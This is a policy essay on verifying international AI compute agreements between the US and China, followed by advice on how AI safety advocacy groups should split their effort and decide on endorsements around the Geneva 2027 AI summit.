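Most practical work is on a very small scale. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements from an H200 that Amodo supplied. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari present software for spotting hidden training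 and claim the best results so far. A rack holds a few dozen chips, so none of this shows that the methods would work across 300,000.

The most useful test may be one that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running on racks of H100 servers. In it, a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. A rival government will want to know how often attempts to cheat were caught, and developers testing their own tools can't credibly answer that.

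### Looking for undeclared sites

A data centre with 300,000 H100s would use roughly 400 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites. Training spread across many small sites is a bigger problem. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train one model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres too.

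People who work at a secret site could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer at a Chinese military site would have far more to fear than one in the United States, where speaking up can still look risky. Three OpenAI researchers said in October 2026 that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

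Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the nuclear material that countries declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site the agency was already visiting. After the programme was discovered, governments agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one at a time to see what could carry over to AI.

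### Protecting secrets

Monitoring could reveal what a government or company most wants to protect, such as a model's parameters, its training methods or military uses of the data centre. Harack and colleagues consider this the main political difficulty for some agreements.

One answer is confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing the data to each other. The inspector might learn only whether a model passed a test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could hack current versions, and foreign intelligence services are among the most capable attackers.

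Harack and colleagues also propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. Developers would send encrypted records there, the computers would check them against the earlier commitments, and only the results would come out. Nobody has built one. Both sides would have to inspect the hardware, but they can't check the whole structure of a modern chip without destroying it. Simpler devices such as network taps can use older chips, which the two sides could make together.

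Governments have accepted some exposure before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although the information could have helped an attacker. In 1988 and 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A similar mock inspection at a British data centre would be a sensible next step, and it wouldn't need another country's permission.

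### How long it would take, and who is paying

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. It is still unknown how much it would cost to install network devices everywhere, or how long it would take.

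Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of unsolved problems. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about existing confidential computing and see a chance of rolling it out quickly on some of the world's AI chips. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence could each become a separate layer of verification, while Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on staff too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own.

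*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that some of the work has to happen in sequence. A government that starts after a disaster may therefore be unable to speed it up much by spending more. The three surveys agree on the need to start early, but they aren't fully independent, because Scher also contributed to the Oxford survey and Miles Brundage worked on both that survey and Baker's.

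The five years of serious effort have hardly begun. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work on verification full time, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on technical work for international agreements is below £15 million. That is roughly $20 million, slightly less than the two AI political networks spent on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Milton runs Amodo and discloses that his firm would benefit from more funding, so his estimates need an independent check. But even five times his spending estimate would be tiny compared with the hundreds of billions going into data centres.

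Philanthropists and governments have both paid for parts of the work. Longview's call offered between $2 million and $10 million. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a report on the sealed-processor design (cited in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Milton wants the AI Security Institute to start its own verification team and thinks £10 million would put Britain in the lead.

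### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. By an estimate based on LinkedIn figures, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

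The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The text names no tool, budget or deadline, so it gives a ministry little to act on. Amodo suggests specific claims the tools could verify, for example that a group of chips is only answering users' requests, or that a model doing AI research inside a company has passed agreed tests. The firm says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most.

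Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that the letter understates the danger and that better security and oversight would not contain AI systems that improve themselves. If he is right, governments will need tools to verify a complete halt. A halt may be easier to verify in some ways, because inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training, but a single hidden site would matter more.

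### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators is a useful partial measure because it needs no new hardware. Evaluators with enough access could see whether the company runs the tests it describes and whether it uses a model internally before testing it. They would also learn what records a developer keeps, which treaty designers would need to know.

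But embedded evaluators cannot verify a limit on computing power by themselves. They cannot tell what 300,000 chips are doing without measurements, or find computers the company hasn't disclosed. Two companies' promises also provide no evidence about Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Even a thorough report on Anthropic may not convince the Chinese government if the evaluators need the company's permission to be there.

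Government evaluators would have a similar problem abroad. Officials at the US government's testing centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt the centre's findings, just as an American one would doubt those of a Chinese institute. Each side would want its own inspectors, or a third party that neither controls.

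### Are tools scarcer than political will?

Critics of putting verification first say that governments mainly lack the will to limit AI. Harack and colleagues partly agree, writing that AI computing will stay largely unverifiable unless governments want to change that. President Trump opposes both pacing frontier AI development and binding regulation, as Rob Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and working network taps would not change his mind.

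Governments can also restrain their own companies without verifying that rivals do the same. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. American officials did this without asking China to take similar steps. But these delays lasted only weeks, and a multi-year limit on training would hurt the United States much more if China ignored it.

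There is some evidence on the other side. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among American developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that none of them can risk doing it alone. Amodei has said he would like more time, and that the obstacle is the difficulty of reaching an enforceable agreement with rival countries. A chief executive risks little by saying this while no such agreement is possible, so the statement is only weak evidence of what he would accept if the tools to verify one existed.

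The history of nuclear testing supports both answers. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections, so the limits of verification shaped the deal. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration would not ratify the treaty, saying that it could not verify Soviet compliance well enough. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the 1974 treaty came into force two years later. Milton and Amodo both cite this experiment as a model. The experiment helped, but relations had also improved greatly under Gorbachev, and it is hard to say how much of the earlier objection was really about verification.

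The Reagan case also weakens the claim that verification work does not legitimize any country's race. A government that wants to keep racing can say it would accept limits once verification tools are ready, and then keep raising the standard they must meet. Advocates can make this harder by getting governments to state in advance how much hidden computing they would tolerate.

Not all agreements need strong checks at the start. In 1972 the superpowers limited their missile launchers and relied on their own satellites to watch each other, which worked because launchers are large. The same year, states agreed to ban biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret programme. A first AI agreement could begin with things that are easy to see, such as very large new data centres. It would be riskier to start with a training limit that a country could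 break inside an ordinary-looking building.

Verification tools would have some value even if no treaty used them. Customers could confirm which model they were paying for, and regulators could check a developer's reports. Baker and colleagues add that checking how buyers use exported chips might allow the United States to replace some of its blanket export bans. The main reason to build the tools now is that political will can change faster than hardware can. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and a serious accident could change opinion sooner. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to unusually quick cooperation.

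Verification therefore has to come before a strict limit on training that the United States and China would both trust, and engineers have to start work on it before the two governments are ready to sign. National laws, incident reporting and agreements among allies can go ahead without it.

### What diplomats could contribute

Engineers can build a network tap without diplomats, but they cannot decide what the other side would accept as proof. They need officials from rival states to say which claims matter and how much error they would tolerate. They also need real data centres to test in, and shared standards for counting operations and for the records developers must keep. The tests must also include Chinese chips, because a method that works only on Nvidia's hardware would leave much of China's computing power unchecked.

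The summits have contributed very little to work on verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* set out a plan in 2024 for governments to develop safeguards through the summits and later try out data-centre audits and inspections. No summit is publicly known to have led to a trial inspection or a joint experiment. Bletchley helped indirectly by giving a public launch to the British institute that later tried confidential testing. The summits also brought American and Chinese officials together, which the network of testing institutes doesn't do because China is not a member. The new talks between Washington and Beijing could now do that too.

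Milton wants Britain to make verification a central topic in Geneva and to arrange international experiments during 2027. An experiment would be more useful than a sentence in a declaration, and it could be small. American and Chinese engineers could take turns trying to hide a training run from each other on a few hundred rented chips in Switzerland, using public models so that neither side risked revealing secrets. Both governments would have to let their engineers take part, but they wouldn't need to agree on a text.

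## How should an advocacy group divide its effort?

Organising that experiment, or doing any other work on the Geneva summit, takes people away from other work, and AI safety groups have few to spare. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. About 500 of them did non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from 100 in 2022. A reader commented that the post leaves out dozens of organisations, so the real total is probably higher.

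Nobody seems to have published how much the field spends on policy. If each of those 500 people costs $150,000 a year, the total is $75 million, only a little more than Public First spent on the 2026 midterm elections. Even the Future of Life Institute, which calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, lists "35+" full-time staff in the profile under a *Statement* by its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026). The institute has had a Head of Summits, Imane Bello, who wrote a preview of the Paris summit (2025). That one post is less than 3% of the institute's staff but would be a tenth of a ten-person group.

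There is no published figure for what a summit costs a small organisation either. The table gives a rough estimate for a group that sends two people to Geneva. It assumes that each person costs the same $150,000 a year, plus $3,500 for flights, hotels and meals.

| | Attend for a week | Spend four months trying to change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $6,000 | $100,000 |
| Travel | $7,000 | $7,000 |
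| Total | $13,000 | $107,000 |
| Share of a $1.5 million budget | 1% | 7% |

Almost all the cost of serious engagement is staff time. Having two people spend the spring on the declaration costs much more than hotels in Geneva, so a group can save more by limiting staff time than by cutting travel expenses.

### A simple model

Suppose a group is deciding whether to work on a summit text and then endorse it. The net value is:

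net value of endorsing = qG − sL

G is the value of a useful mechanism, such as a promise by governments to publish safety test results by a certain date, and q is the chance that the group's effort secures it. L is the harm if the endorsement makes a weak text or a national race look acceptable to people who could have objected, and s is the chance that it does. The group should compare the result with V, the value of the same effort in its best alternative, such as work on a bill.

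The following numbers are invented. Let G be 100, L be 20 and V be 1.

| Option | Chance of securing the mechanism (q) | Chance of adding legitimacy that matters (s) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the text and endorse it | 2% | Unknown | 2 − 20s |
| Work on the text without endorsing it | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| Best alternative | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1 |

Endorsing is the best choice only while s is below 3%. Above that, the group does better to attend and lobby without endorsing anything, which is worth 1.4, although endorsing still beats the alternative until s reaches 5%. If V rises to 2, perhaps because a bill at home is close to a vote, the group should drop the summit, because attending is still worth 1.4 and endorsing is worth less than 2 if it carries any risk.

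In this example, the endorsement adds only half a percentage point to the chance of success. A host might accept a clause in exchange for public support, or invite a friendly group to help carry out the text. But a group that praises the text without having bargained for anything gains almost nothing and still takes the full risk. States settle the wording before outsiders can endorse it, so a group that might endorse should tell the host early what it wants in return.

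V has to cover the same amount of work as the option it replaces. A group that sends someone for a week gives up only a week of other work, so a very small chance of success can justify the trip. The group should expect much more from four months of lobbying.

### Splitting the effort

Most groups can divide their time between summits and other work, and diminishing returns are a reason to do so. An advocate's first two weeks on a summit might produce a clear proposal and a meeting with the host. By the tenth week, the advocate may be chasing officials who have already read the proposal.

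Suppose a group has 14 person-months, and the value of each kind of work is a fixed multiplier times the square root of the months spent on it. The multipliers, again invented, are 3 for national law, 2 for verification and 1 for the summit.

| Work | Multiplier | Person-months | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Verification | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Summit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 14 |

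This is the best split because an extra month would add about the same value in any of the three places. Putting all 14 months into national law would produce a total value of only about 11.2. The summit is the weakest option but still gets one month, because the first month there adds more than a tenth month on the bill would.

Some work produces almost nothing until enough people are doing it, though. It may take a month to learn which committee matters for a bill, so a group of three should often choose one subject and stay with it. Diminishing returns apply more to the whole field than to each group. If five organisations are already sending proposals to the Swiss government, a sixth will probably add little, and it should first find out what the others have asked for.

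### Why the chances are hard to estimate

Four summits are too few to calculate how often advocates succeed, and delegations make their most important demands in private. The US demanded that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, but the demand became public only on the summit's first day, as RUSI notes. Groups that had been asking France for stronger language since the previous autumn may have had almost no chance, but they couldn't have known that.

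The host's attitude is a better clue to q. Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*, so advocates had some reason to lower their estimate well before the American demand became public. The number of countries matters too. Jessica Galissaire, a policy expert, told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text, the result is often very weak.

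For the Geneva summit, a group could ask Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, whether her office plans a declaration and whether it will read wording proposed by outsiders. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss government has made her responsible for carrying out the summit's aims. Her answers would help the group judge its chances of influencing a declaration much better than the summit's motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", which would suit almost any declaration.

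No experiment has measured the other probability, s, but a group can work with a range. If it thinks s is between 1% and 10%, endorsing in the first example is worth between 1.8 and 0. Attending without endorsing is worth 1.4 whatever s is, so a group that is unsure about s should usually choose that option.

### What advocates have done at the summits

The Future of Life Institute has tried most of the available tactics. About seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, it proposed its own declaration and a post-summit plan in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). The British hosts then selected it as a civil society participant, according to its advice to France, *FLI AI Action Summit Recommendations* (2024). Bello (2024) summarises what the institute wanted from the Paris summit: dialogue between the United States and China, clear international red lines, and EU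 rules that include the Seoul commitments.

The Paris statement contained none of these. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice later included safety frameworks, but independent experts were already drafting it before the summit. The United States and China announced their dialogue a year and a half after the summit, following a meeting between their presidents. The institute's requests were sensible, but governments acted on them outside the summit.

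CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that the institute called on countries not to sign the summit declaration because it was extremely vague and lacked ambition. This second-hand account gives neither the institute's exact words nor a date, though it fits Max Tegmark's public attack on the text. There is no sign that the call changed any government's decision. The United States refused to sign, but CSIS reports that it had a very different objection, to the language on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

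A year later the institute was advising India, the next host, despite having attacked the Paris text. In *FLI AI Impact Summit Recommendations* (2026), it asked for joint ways to evaluate extreme risks and offered its expertise, though this does not show that India listened. The recommendations also came late. A footnote shows that the institute checked a web page on 5 February, so it finished them no earlier than that. Five days later, delegates in Brussels had a draft almost identical to the final declaration.

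Other advocates publicly criticised the Paris text once it leaked. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft of 30 January was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nick Moës of The Future Society, which had run a consultation before the summit, praised a planned observatory on AI's energy use but asked for stronger international work on systemic risks. Moës's approach is useful because it lets a group praise one measure without giving the host a quotation that endorses the whole text. Neither these responses nor a public petition, *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit!*, visibly affected the safety section, which changed very little between the leaked draft and the final statement.

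Praising a government for refusing to sign a summit declaration can also backfire. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the declaration "actively worse than nothing" and thought Britain was right not to sign. He quotes another commentator who was proud of both Britain and the United States for refusing. But Mowshowitz also notes that the American delegation had demanded the removal of language on severe risk, so an advocate who praises a refusal may be helping a government that wants less safety than the declaration offers.

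Scientists have had more success writing their own texts. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris the week before the 2025 summit. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). In April, Singapore's government hosted an exchange on AI safety research. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that Paris had created a false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and he praised Singapore for correcting it. States could not veto the documents these meetings produced, but they did not have to act on them either. Chatham House recommends that experts first develop and test ideas in small meetings and that governments adopt them later at larger ones.

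Side events are a less promising way to change a declaration. About 100 took place around the Paris summit over some ten days, and CSIS writes that advocates, academics and other non-commercial participants seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in New Delhi, where their side event attracted more than 400 people. Hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

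A few well-placed people may do better. Jeni Tennison, who leads the British group Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald that few civil society groups took part at Bletchley but that their influence was visible in the chair's summary, though she doesn't identify the passages. She also writes that more than 100 people and organisations outside the summit signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak, other groups ran a parallel programme called the AI Fringe, and a panel of eleven members of the public observed and judged the discussions. Critics of the G7 held a counter-summit on AI and inequality in Geneva in June 2026 (Swissinfo, *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI*, 2026), so Swiss organisers may see similar activity.

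### Insiders and outsiders in other movements

Advocates often disagree about whether protesters help or hurt the people who negotiate. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received much more money from outside supporters during the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent. White donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates as an alternative to the radicals, but the urban riots and the movement's wider success happened at the same time, so the cause is hard to isolate.

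Experiments deal with that problem better. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked 2,772 people to read about activist groups for animal rights or the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands alone did not.

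A real protest gave a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduce support for the movement behind them. Disruption can therefore help a moderate organisation while reducing public sympathy for the protesters and their movement.

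These studies give AI safety groups only a little guidance, and not enough to justify disruptive protests such as blocking a road in Geneva. They measured public opinion, but ministers and diplomats decide the wording of a declaration. A campaign that demands a halt to AI development but protests peacefully also may not create the contrast, since its tactics are ordinary.

Cooperation seems to work best when protesters demand something negotiators have already worked out. In the 1990s, environmental groups and timber businesses created the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests. Rainforest Action Network then spent two years protesting against Home Depot, the American hardware chain. In 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to prefer certified wood. The protests gave it a reason to act, and it had a specific standard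 to agree to because certification already existed. Before Geneva, campaigners outside and institutes inside could likewise ask for the same thing, such as the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

Leaving is a harder tactic to use well. Global Witness, a campaign group, had helped expose the diamond trade that paid for African civil wars, and it took part in the Kimberley Process, the certification scheme that governments launched in 2003. It left in December 2011, after the scheme allowed exports from Zimbabwean diamond fields where soldiers had killed miners, arguing that shoppers still couldn't tell whether their diamonds financed violence. Partnership Africa Canada, its main ally at the start, stayed to press for reform but gave up in 2017. The scheme's members decide by consensus, and at the end of 2024 they still had not agreed to widen their definition of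 a conflict diamond.

Neither staying nor leaving fixed the scheme. But Global Witness had a stronger reason to leave than a group at an AI summit does, because customers relied on the certificates when they bought diamonds. An AI summit doesn't certify its attendees, so a group can avoid most of the risk by refusing to endorse it.

### Conditions to set before Geneva

An advocacy group should now write down its conditions for supporting the Swiss text, while it has no relationship with the host to protect. If it waits until June, it will have to decide in a hurry, with an official asking for a quotation.

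Advocates should endorse a text only if it includes a specific task that concerns severe risks, a deadline, and a result that outsiders can see. The table applies these tests to earlier texts.

| Text | Specific task on severe risk | Date | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, Seoul 2024 | Yes: safety frameworks | Yes: the Paris summit | Yes |
| Ministers' statement, Seoul 2024 | Yes: proposals for risk thresholds | Yes: before the Paris summit | Not promised |
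| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes: repository of test findings | No | Yes |

Only the company commitments from Seoul pass, and they are also the summit promises with the clearest effect on what companies did. Five texts are too few to show that the tests work, especially since the Seoul record helped suggest the tests. A host could also pass them with a trivial promise, such as one to publish a list of existing policies by a set date. The group should therefore also ask whether a promise would require anyone to do something they weren't already doing.

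These tests are much weaker than what many advocates want. In a September 2026 statement, Aguirre called for licences before companies develop or release AI systems, liability for companies and executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He addressed these demands to every country, and national governments would have to enforce them. A group that made them its conditions for endorsing the Geneva text would never endorse anything, and the Swiss would have no reason to bargain with it.

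The dates below assume that the Swiss follow roughly the same calendar as India did.

| When | What the group should do |
|---|---|
| End of January 2027 | Send its conditions to Gianotti's office and to its own government. Ask whether there will be a declaration and who may comment on drafts |
| Mid-April | If it has no clear answer, leave one person on the summit and return the others to their usual work |
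| Mid-May to early June | Get the draft from a friendly official. Object privately, with replacement wording |
| About 10 June | If the draft still fails and no delegation will take up the objection, decide whether to dissent in public |
| 22 June | Compare the final text with the conditions and respond the same day |
| November | Decide whether to work on the next summit |

In January, advocates can quote Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the UN dialogue in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), and ask what that means for the declaration. The Swiss government has also said that sponsors will not have undue influence on the event, which should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Advocates can ask it to publish the sponsors' names and contributions.

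An advocacy group should publicly dissent from a weak summit text if the text drops a promise that governments made earlier or presents voluntary measures as a substitute for law, or if the host cites the group's participation as a sign of support. If the text merely has little substance, the group can ignore it and save its credibility with journalists. A dissent should identify the missing sentence and quote the wording the group proposed, so that a legislator can use it later.

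Asking governments not to sign is a more serious step, and it makes sense only if they have a better alternative to defend. In February 2025 they had none, so a refusal could be read in almost any way. By June 2027 a government could refuse a weak declaration and point to the Norwegian and Finnish call, which 32 states had signed by late November. Few governments would be willing to embarrass Switzerland by refusing, but a private warning that some are considering a refusal could still improve the draft.

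The decision to stop attending should depend on the next host as well as on Geneva. Hickok and colleagues note that the series has no secretariat, no system for tracking promises and no open process for choosing hosts. The United Arab Emirates has said it will host in 2028, but they describe this as unconfirmed. If the Geneva text fails the tests, it will be the third in a row to fail, and a group should then stop lobbying on the wording of declarations unless the new host agrees to show drafts to outsiders or proposes a specific task. It can still send someone to side events for a week. A group that leaves can usually return later. Hundreds of environmental campaigners walked out of the UN climate talks in Warsaw in 2013, and many of their organisations were back the following year.

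### Different answers for different groups

A ten-person group has 60 person-months between January and the end of June. The table gives rough judgements of how many to spend on Geneva. A group with an unusually good contact in the Swiss government should spend more.

| Group | Person-months on Geneva | Best use of them | Endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute | About 6 | Design one mechanism or run a joint experiment | Only the part it helped to design |
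| Mass campaign | About 3 | Press and protests at home before ministers settle their positions | No, unless governments open treaty talks |
| National policy group in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels | About 3 | Brief its own delegation | Only if the text passes the tests |
| National policy group elsewhere | 12 to 15 | Supply its government with wording and allies | Only if the text passes the tests |

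A technical institute has the best chance of securing something useful, because officials who want a testing standard need someone to write it. But its approval of a whole declaration would influence legislators more than a campaigner's would, so s is higher. Its staff are also hard to replace. If only about 15 engineers in the world work full time on verification, sending two of them to panel discussions for a month is a poor use of their time, though a joint experiment with Chinese engineers could justify the trip.

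A mass campaign has much less influence on the details of a text. PauseAI argues that a summit is the only way to get a pause, because a pause needs a treaty and countries have to meet to negotiate one. It cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals. In both cases, governments had authorised negotiators to write a binding text, but no AI summit has had such a mandate. Until one does, a mass campaign can achieve more by using news coverage of the summit to pressure legislators at home. If it endorsed a weak declaration, it would also risk losing the supporters who make politicians pay attention to it.

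For a national policy group, the answer depends mostly on V. Suppose a group in Sacramento could produce a value of 5 by working on the next frontier AI bill. Attending the summit, which is worth 1.4, would be a mistake. A group in Nairobi can't do much about American developers through Kenyan law, so its best alternative might be worth only 0.5, which would make the summit an excellent use of its time. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes and has signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. The group could spend the winter persuading its foreign ministry to ask for one promise with a deadline in Geneva, and looking for two or three other governments to support the request.
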